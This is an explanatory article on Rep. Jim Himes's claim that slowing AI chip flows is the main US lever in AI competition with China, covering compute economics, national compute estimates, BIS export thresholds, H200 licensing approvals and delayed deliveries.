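# Jim Himes's claim that chip restrictions are the main US lever over China in AI

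## What Himes said at Brookings

Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, is the senior minority member of the US House Intelligence Committee. On October 21, 2026, he briefly discussed competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington. He said that the United States will not lead forever but should keep its lead for as long as it can, and that its one real lever for doing so is to slow the flow of advanced chips to China.

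The chips are processors that do the heavy arithmetic AI models require. American companies design and sell nearly all of them, as Finer (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China, on the theory that a country with fewer chips will build and run weaker AI. Himes argued for that policy in three sentences, and people in Washington dispute part of each one.

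### The event

Brookings's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative hosted the discussion, titled "AI on the ballot: Data centers and the 2026 midterms", which had little to do with export policy. The announcement, Brookings's *AI on the ballot* (2026), describes the subject as how decisions about where companies build AI, and how people use it, had become part of the choice facing voters. Brookings's *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) recounts that by late summer candidates in both parties were running advertisements against data centers, the buildings that house AI chips by the thousand.

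The South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, reported Himes's remarks the next day. Guancha (观察者网), a Shanghai news site, published a Chinese version of the SCMP report the same day, titled *美议员承认：没法一直领先中国，那就下重手* (2026). The other speaker in that account is Kyle Chan, who described himself as a fellow in Brookings's John L. Thornton China Center in his April testimony to a House committee (Chan, 2026). Chan forecast that if China's chip output grows, Chinese companies may offer other countries packages of models, hardware and even energy supply.

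Himes also discussed the allegation that foreign adversaries are stirring up American opposition to data centers. He said there were many claims that the Chinese and two or three others were spreading inflammatory material on the subject, but acknowledged that he did not know whether the claims were true. President Trump, by contrast, had told Fox News in August that China was behind a large part of the opposition, according to Guancha. Himes's uncertainty carries some weight because he sees intelligence that most members of Congress do not. It is still weak evidence either way, since a member with classified knowledge has reasons to be vague in public.

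### "Only", "key" and "main"

Chinese reports of Himes's remark about chips differ in wording and in what they claim. Guancha quotes him directly as calling the restrictions the 唯一真正的杠杆 ("only real lever"), but the article's opening summary calls them a 关键筹码 ("key bargaining chip"). *美议员承认：没法一直领先中国，那就下重手 芯片限制成主要手段* (2026), from the portal China.com (中华网), moves further from the quotation and reports that Himes sees limiting the supply of chips as the "main" method of slowing China's progress.

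A direct quotation, even a translated one, is more reliable than a summary, so the stronger claim is the better one to attribute to Himes. The Chinese phrase establishes the meaning of what he said but not his exact English wording, because it is a translation.

The difference matters because someone who calls chip restrictions the "key" or "main" lever can still accept that others work, while a single other measure that prolonged the lead to a similar degree would refute the claim that they are the "only real" lever. The word "real" makes that claim easier to defend, since it allows for other levers that accomplish little.

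Some people who agree with Himes about the importance of chips would not endorse the stronger version of his claim. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called controls on chipmaking equipment the "single most decisive leverage point" in the technology competition. McGuire argued that nobody can manufacture advanced chips without equipment from the United States and its allies. Withholding that equipment limits what China can produce at home, but it does not directly affect the flow of finished chips into the country, which is what Himes was talking about. His remark, as Guancha reports it, does not cover equipment. A listener could stretch it to cover both, in which case Himes and McGuire would be close to agreement.

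The term "bargaining chip" implies something a negotiator holds in order to trade it, an idea that isn't in the quotation. Himes was describing a tool for keeping a lead, and a government would lose that tool by trading it away.

Himes also spoke only of slowing the flow of chips, not stopping it, although Guancha's headline rendered this as "strike hard". Other members of Congress do want to stop it. Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June 2026 that the United States could stay ahead, and even extend its lead, if it could prevent China from getting American AI chips, according to an article posted by the Office of Sen. Banks (2026). Every smuggled chip is a failure by Mast's standard, whereas Himes's allows for some leakage. Judging the restrictions by Himes's standard means comparing how many chips China gets, how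 good they are and how late they arrive with what it would have bought freely. This makes his position easier to defend but harder to test, because he didn't say how many chips would count as a slow flow.

### Three claims in one remark

The remark contains three claims, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

Himes's first point is that the United States leads now but will not lead permanently. Researchers can check the current lead by comparing models, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. The loss of that lead is a forecast, and Himes gave no date for it. He was also speaking only of the most capable models. A country can trail in those and still do well at using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, which is the aim of much of China's official planning.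 Chan told the House committee in April that Chinese policymakers see AI more as something to put to use and are not aiming at "artificial general intelligence", AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks. If Chan is right, the lead Himes wants to prolong is in an area that the Chinese government has not made its main concern.

The second claim is that the lead is worth prolonging. This is a value judgment, and Himes offered no argument for it in the published remarks. Chhabra (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the usual argument in Senate testimony, which is that American military, intelligence, economic and scientific leadership may depend on winning at the frontier of AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The second claim is also harder to judge if the first is true, because the value of a temporary lead depends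 on how long it lasts, what the United States does in the meantime, and what the effort costs.

The third claim is that chips are the means. This is true only if having fewer chips would hold back Chinese AI, the US government can reduce the number that reach China, and no other measure would work about as well.

Chhabra came close to arguing for that last part. He told the senators that leadership in AI depends on energy, talent and "compute", the computing power that chips provide, and that China invests heavily in all three but meaningfully lags only in compute. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. If compute is China's weak point, it is a natural place to apply pressure, but the United States could also stay ahead by moving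 faster itself. In Brookings' analysis, Chinese laboratories lack compute partly because of the export restrictions and partly because they have less money to spend.

### What Himes's office allows him to do

A congressional committee's "ranking member" is its senior member from the minority party. The House Intelligence Committee oversees the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the other US intelligence agencies, and it drafts the annual bill that authorizes their budgets. Its ranking member leads the committee's minority members and staff, questions witnesses, proposes amendments and reads classified material. He also belongs to the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders whom the president must inform of even the most closely held covert operations.

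Himes cannot schedule a hearing, issue a subpoena or bring a bill to a vote unless the majority agrees. Chips are also largely the business of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export control law and questioned the official in charge of the controls at a budget hearing in July 2026. The Intelligence Committee can contribute knowledge of what China is buying, stealing and building. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) covered a hearing held a week after the budget hearing, where Himes sat beside the committee's Republican chairman, Rick Crawford of Arkansas, while former officials testified that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology.

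At Brookings, then, Himes was recommending a lever that other people control. The Democrats won the House in November, and VoteWiser's *Democrats to question Jensen Huang on what information he gave Alice Huang*, a repost of a Guardian article about the committee's plans to question the head of the chip designer Nvidia, calls Himes the committee's incoming chairman. A chairman sets the agenda and can compel testimony, but he does not decide which chips leave the country.

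He has not softened his view since October. In a December 3 post, Himes (2026) wrote that on advanced chips and China "national security must come before profits", and that a compliance department means nothing if a company's incentives work against it.

### Chips, models and licenses

An AI chip performs many simple calculations at once. This suits it to AI models, which are in practice enormous sets of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are American examples, and Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese one. Compute is the number of operations that a set of chips can perform, or has performed. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

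An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the numerical precision common in AI work. Suppose a company runs 10,000 of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and achieves 40 percent of the maximum speed. The total is

10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

With 5,000 chips the same job takes 200 days, if nothing else changes. This is the simplest way that slowing the flow of chips to a country could slow its AI. Real companies have other options, such as finding a method that needs fewer operations. They also use far more chips than this example does. Chhabra spoke of hundreds of thousands of chips working together, and soon millions.

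Companies use compute to train AI models and to run them. In training, the computer works through vast amounts of data and adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens each time a person asks the model a question or a software agent uses it to carry out a task. Training a given model takes a lot of compute but eventually ends, while the need for inference grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. A company short of chips has to divide them between the two, so a restriction may leave it able to train a good model but unable to serve many customers.

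A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. People usually state a lead in months because a model that was at the frontier in spring may be well behind it by winter. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Chen and LaMattina (2026) reported in *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented an open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and said that it rivaled the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI in coding and general reasoning at a lower cost. Chip restrictions do not directly control such a model after its release, because anyone in any country who has the file and enough computing power can run it.

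Export controls are rules that forbid sending listed goods abroad without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules, handles license applications and pursues violators. It can approve a sale, refuse it or attach conditions, so the government can reduce a flow of goods without ending it. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. At the July hearing, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended a request to double the bureau's budget for fiscal year 2027, partly to keep advanced AI chips from reaching China, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026), a Republican who took part.

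### The Chinese government's response

Guancha set Himes's remarks beside the Chinese foreign ministry's usual response to such restrictions, which was not a reply to Himes in particular. The ministry has repeatedly urged the United States to correct what it calls protectionism and unilateral bullying, and to stop suppressing Chinese technology companies and the Chinese AI industry. It promises firm measures to protect China's right to develop and the legitimate interests of Chinese companies. It also says that AI concerns the welfare of all humanity, that governments should narrow the digital divide between countries, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or impose technological blockades.

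The Chinese government condemns the United States for withholding chips, but it has also turned away some that it could have had. Chinese authorities effectively banned imports of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the US rules, by opening a security investigation into it. SCMP's *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice* (2026) recounts that they also kept out the much stronger H200 when the Trump administration permitted its export months later. The flow of chips that Himes wants to slow therefore depends on both governments, and a fall in Chinese purchases is not by itself evidence that the US restrictions caused it.

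## How computing power affects AI progress

Himes's remark assumes that a country with fewer AI chips will make slower progress in AI. Companies use compute for preliminary experiments, the final training run that produces a model, reinforcement learning, and running finished models for customers and their own researchers. A chip shortage affects each use differently. The final training run gets the most attention, but it is probably the easiest for a determined country to protect.

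### The final training run

The time a training run takes is given by a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

The last term allows for the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another. Take a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a size chosen only for illustration, on 100,000 H100s that each achieve 40 percent of a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second:

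5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days.

The same run takes about two years on 20,000 chips, and by then competitors would have better models. A company in that position would more likely train a smaller, weaker model than accept the delay.

*Huawei Horinger*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, it would finish the run in about six months. The site has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Colossus 2 would finish in less than two weeks. Even so, one large Chinese site is enough for a run of this size if its owner uses all of it for one model for half a year.

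Under the formula, more chips can make up for slower ones, and in practice this works up to a point. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. IFP estimated that Chinese laboratories with access to Hoppers could build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50 percent higher cost.

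Training runs keep growing, however. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a run could need millions by 2030. Epoch AI projects that the Inner Mongolia site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the 2030 estimates are even roughly right, a site that size will not be enough to train a frontier model by the end of the decade.

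### Experiments and reinforcement learning

Before a final training run, researchers use a great deal of compute to test designs, training data and settings on smaller models, and many of these trials fail. Epoch AI estimates, in a note to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs, and sees the same pattern at other laboratories. A company with fewer chips has to test fewer ideas, or test them on models so small that the results may not hold for a large one.

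Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, made the same point about his earlier business, the hedge fund High-Flyer. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes a 2023 interview in which he said the fund had always wanted to run larger experiments, so it always deployed as much computing power as possible. The fund started with one chip and had 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019.

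DeepSeek put the cost of training one of its models at $5.576 million, when American companies were spending hundreds of millions. The figure misled many people in early 2025. In testimony to the House science committee that April, Allen pointed out that it covers only the final, successful run, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, which works out to about 2.8 million chip-hours. It leaves out the hundreds of experiments that made the run possible, the later fine-tuning and the cost of serving the model to users.

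Reinforcement learning usually comes after the model has learned from its main body of text. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The computer then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A large part of the work is inference, because the model has to generate every attempt in full. Chips that are good at inference are therefore also useful for training.

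### Inference, for customers and for agents

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI, which serves around a billion users, used roughly half its compute for inference and half for research and development (R&D), after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. A company with few chips faces a harder choice between serving users and doing R&D. Releasing an open-weight model partly avoids this choice because whoever downloads the model supplies the chips to run it, but the developer then earns little from much of the use.

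Running a software agent takes more compute than answering a person's questions. An agent on a long task may run the model thousands of times, and one person can start many agents at once, so the number of chips limits how many agents can work at the same time. Some of those agents now help to build AI. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That pace cannot last, because it would lead to a 4,000-fold increase in a year. But it means that a laboratory can use spare chips to run agents that do research, and those agents need still more chips to run the experiments they design.

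Counting H100-equivalents is a poor way to measure the capacity to run AI agents, because the unit reflects only how fast a chip does arithmetic. Inference also depends on how quickly the chip fetches data from memory and exchanges it with other chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* takes these factors into account and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

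Measuring China's chips by arithmetic speed can understate its capacity to serve AI users. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the H200, but its memory is fast. It is arguably better than the H100 at serving users, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents when measured by arithmetic speed.

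### The case that compute is decisive

In his June testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) listed talent, capital, energy, data and compute as factors in the competition and said compute was likely to be the decisive one. He reasoned that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale, because the laboratory with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems.

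Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, made a slightly different claim. He told senators in December 2025 that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" limits the claim, because the US government cannot take away China's engineers or its power stations, and by Chhabra's figures China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Chips could therefore be the best place to apply pressure even if they were not the most important input.

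Adamson, Khan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by elimination in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, an October 2025 IFP report. They observed that China produces more science and engineering doctorates than the United States, has several times its electricity generating capacity, and can use the same public internet data, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek is as efficient as its American competitors. That leaves chips as the main American advantage.

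An argument by elimination can show where the United States is ahead, but not how much AI progress a given number of chips produces. The inputs to that progress also affect one another. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang, points out that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they get more compute there, so a chip shortage may also cause China to lose talent.

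Even without US export controls, Chinese companies would own fewer chips than American ones because they spend less. Chan told the House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

### RAND's argument about total compute

*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the research organization RAND, offers an explanation for why Chinese companies keep producing good models despite the importance of compute. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with much less compute overall can still set aside enough for a few important projects. It is therefore harder for restrictions to stop one training run than to hold back a whole industry.

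RAND compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many units or try out many new products, and each unit costs more. In AI this would mean fewer companies at the frontier, fewer models in training at once and less capacity to serve customers at home and abroad. RAND also compares AI systems to remote employees. If the United States has ten times the compute, it can put about ten times as many of them to work in drug discovery, logistics and AI research. On this view, total compute matters more than benchmark scores, the results of standard tests of models, because it determines how much work the models can do. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to who leads.

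The ratio of ten is rough. A chart in the same commentary shows the United States with 77 percent of compute and China with 12 percent, a ratio of about six and a half.

RAND also forecast that China would probably match American models during 2025. That overestimated China, since Wang still put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. The error suggests that a shortage of chips may weaken individual models more than RAND expected, though it does not undermine the argument about totals. RAND did allow that the shortage could matter more as clusters grow, because China would need many more of its own weaker chips to keep up, perhaps 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200, and would have to power them all and divide the work among them.

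*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that national totals of computing power can overstate the American lead. The most capable model depends on how much computing power a single project can gather, and American computing power is spread across many competing companies and uses other than AI. If the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips, China could catch up or even take the lead with far fewer chips than the United States.

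Epoch AI's estimates support the first half of that objection. At the end of 2025, five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the roughly 20 million Epoch had counted worldwide. But OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million. To match it, China would have had to pool well over half of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates it had, including chips its companies rent abroad, leaving little for anyone else. The two arguments also concern different goals, since pooling chips might produce the best model but would not provide the chips to run it across an economy.

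### How much of the world's compute each country has

The most recent estimate of where AI chips have gone comes from Epoch AI, which in October 2026 calculated national shares from customs records and figures for domestically made chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China. According to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which makes shipments easier to follow. China received about 18 percent of the chips, but its share of computing power is lower because many of those chips are weaker models. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

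China's share is much smaller in an estimate based on ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) drew on sales data, company filings and analysts' estimates, and found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the compute in leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned over 70 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei.

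A ChinaTalk article that appears to date from spring 2026 estimated China's computing power from four sources. It counted about 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally, 452,000 that were smuggled in, 904,000 that Chinese companies made, and just over a million that they rented in other countries, which is the largest and least certain figure. The total is about 2.8 million, or 14 percent of the 20 million worldwide, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its known models and arrived at nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

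These figures conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Counting only purchases through easily visible channels, Chinese companies own perhaps a twentieth of the world's AI compute. About a tenth of the world's AI compute is in China, and Chinese companies can use somewhat more than a tenth. The last figure is the most relevant to Himes's claim, because a company can train a model on rented chips just as it can on its own.

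A country's share of the world's compute can also change quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of compute the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 60 percent of all the compute ever sold. A country that stopped receiving new chips would keep the ones it had, but its share would fall by more than half in a year. This is a good reason to consider the flow of new chips, as Himes did, as well as the existing stock.

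### Whether efficiency can replace chips

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. A common rule of thumb is that the main part of training takes six operations per parameter in use for each piece of text the model reads. DeepSeek and Moonshot use a design called "mixture of experts", which divides a model into many parts and activates only a few of them for each piece of text. The model can then hold a lot of information while the computer does the arithmetic for only a small share of it.

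In the example above, a method that needed only a fifth as many operations would let the company with 20,000 chips finish in 145 days, exactly making up for its shortage. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy group, has similarly argued that DeepSeek's success suggests Chinese developers can adapt to limits on compute.

DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it first appears that a company can do without good chips, because its own chips were fast. It trained on Nvidia's H800, which China could buy legally for about a year. The H800 had about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but a slower connection to other chips, and DeepSeek's engineers found clever ways around that limit.

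More recently, the delivery company Meituan says that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a Chinese company can assemble a large cluster without Nvidia, but 50,000 is still a lot of chips. Some Chinese models also owe part of their ability to American compute, because their developers trained them on the outputs of American models. Chan described to the committee how DeepSeek and Moonshot had reduced their need for compute, but still found Chinese laboratories short of it.

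Supporters of the restrictions reply that efficiency helps companies with more chips at least as much as those with fewer. If the company with 100,000 H100s adopts the same method, it can finish in 29 days, or use the full 145 days for a run five times as large. Chinese developers often publish their methods, so American companies can copy them, while the leading American laboratories keep many of their own secret. Finding such methods also takes compute, as it did in the experiments that led to DeepSeek's cheap final run.

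The reply is right about the ratio of compute between the two countries, but that ratio is not the same as a lead in ability. If ability depended only on a country's total compute, and compute grew 2.5-fold per year, a country with a seventh as much would be about two years behind. Wang's figure is only six to nine months. Efficiency, the concentration of chips in a few projects, and copying have together apparently made up for well over half of the delay that the chip gap alone would predict, though this calculation is crude and cannot separate their effects.

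The reply also matters less if the concern is a particular ability, such as breaking into a power company's network, rather than who is ahead. Each improvement in efficiency reduces the number of chips needed for such an ability, until a country with few chips has enough. Restrictions can delay this, and an American lead may give defenders time to prepare, but having more chips in the United States does not prevent it.

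## What the US restricts and what it has licensed

Companies need a US license to send China AI chips that exceed technical limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since 2022, the government has changed both the limits and how readily it grants licenses. By the time Himes spoke, it had approved the sale to China of hundreds of thousands of chips that it would have refused a year earlier.

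### How BIS scores a chip

BIS's main measure, "total processing performance", combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip handles short numbers faster than long ones, so its quoted speed depends on which length the manufacturer chooses. Multiplying the speed by the bit length largely removes that problem. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a score of about 15,830. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which a chip reaches only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a set pattern. BIS does not count those higher speeds.

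Since October 2023, the US has required a license to export to China any data center chip with a processing performance score of 4,800 or more. The H200 scores more than three times that limit. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 2,370 (148 × 16), or about half the limit.

The 2023 rule also has a lower tier, which starts at a score of 2,400 for chips that have enough performance per square millimeter. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS published the rule and deliberately kept the chip's score about 30 points below that tier.

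### The first controls and the H20

The Biden administration's October 2022 controls already used the 4,800 threshold, but a chip needed a license only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, the chip DeepSeek trained on, and limited its connection to 400 gigabytes per second to stay below 600.

BIS closed that gap a year later by dropping the connection test, which put the H800 far over the limit. It also began to measure performance per square millimeter, to stop companies from getting around the limit by combining many small chips. The controls cover chipmaking equipment too. Since December 2024 they have also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need.

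The 2023 rule also had a weakness. Its score leaves out memory speed, so the H20 was better at running models than its score suggests. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed, which in practice stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China. The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

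Allowing sales of the H200 was a bigger step, since its score is nearly seven times the H20's. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The decision followed trade negotiations with China and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

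### What a license is

An export license lets a particular company send up to a stated quantity of a product to named recipients, usually with conditions. It does not require the company to ship or the customer to buy. BIS takes applications, and officials from the Defense, State and Energy departments can review them and object.

Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a license unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception, and few companies apply. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each sale on its merits. They can still refuse every application, so switching to case-by-case review allows sales but doesn't guarantee any. The number of chips sold then depends on how officials use their discretion, which outsiders can rarely see.

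### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Trump's decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips that score below 21,000 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if their memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and they were already on sale in the United States. BIS evidently fitted these limits to existing products, since the MI325X is just under both and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are well over.

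| Chip | Approximate score | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | No license needed until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,830 | 3,350 | No license needed until late 2023 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

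The rule limits volume in two ways. An applicant has to certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers. For each product, the total computing power it ships to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. For example, a company that had sold 2 million H200s in the United States could send up to 1 million to China. The limit is generous for an older chip because it counts years of past American sales.

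An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory must have an American headquarters and no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped to China from a third country. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H200, so the chips have to cross the Pacific twice.

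The government also uses that detour to collect its 25 percent charge. The chips enter the United States as imports, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the charge as a tariff at that point. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the administration did not charge for the sale itself.

The conditions on customers are the longest part of the rule. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list any intended users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer also needs BIS's agreement to pass on models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. A US laboratory can measure a chip's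 speed but can't determine who will be using it in Beijing a year later. BIS says it will routinely check the applicant's statements, but most of the information comes from the seller, who gets it from the buyer.

### Approvals

The government normally keeps license applications confidential. On November 19, 2026, Representative Mast used his authority as chairman to publish some of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 export control law.

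Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China, and BIS approved about 879,000, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

Measured by arithmetic speed, an H200 is one H100-equivalent and an MI325X is slightly more, so the approved chips amount to at least 879,000 H100-equivalents. If they had all arrived, they would have raised ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million for China by almost a third and nearly tripled the part that China had bought legally. The 3.4 million chips in the applications would have more than doubled the total.

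BIS approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies requested, but this is weak evidence of strict review. The volume limit would probably have ruled out most of the requests anyway. For all the requested chips to qualify, Nvidia and AMD would have needed to sell nearly 7 million of the same two products in the United States. Companies also have a reason to inflate their requests if they expect officials to cut them.

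The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. If the sources are right, the review was less independent than "case-by-case" implies.

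Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies that it believes work with the Chinese military. McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. That percentage matches the four companies' share of approved chips, 272,000 of 879,000, but the records do not show how many of those chips each company received. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg Law, that some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS cleared their licenses. The list does not itself prohibit exports, and BIS applies its own definition of a military user. But the overlap shows that two US departments reached different judgments about the same companies.

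### Deliveries

Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers. In May 2026 Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but had received none. Kessler told the House committee on July 14 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

The Chinese government was the main obstacle. It wants companies to rely less on American technology and required them to get its permission to import H200s. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training models but should prioritize Chinese chips for running them. The permitted total might be fewer than 200,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach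 China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, and most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

Many of them apparently got as far as Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting there. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but the Chinese government separately controls what enters the mainland, so a chip can be legally exported to Hong Kong without being cleared to enter the mainland.

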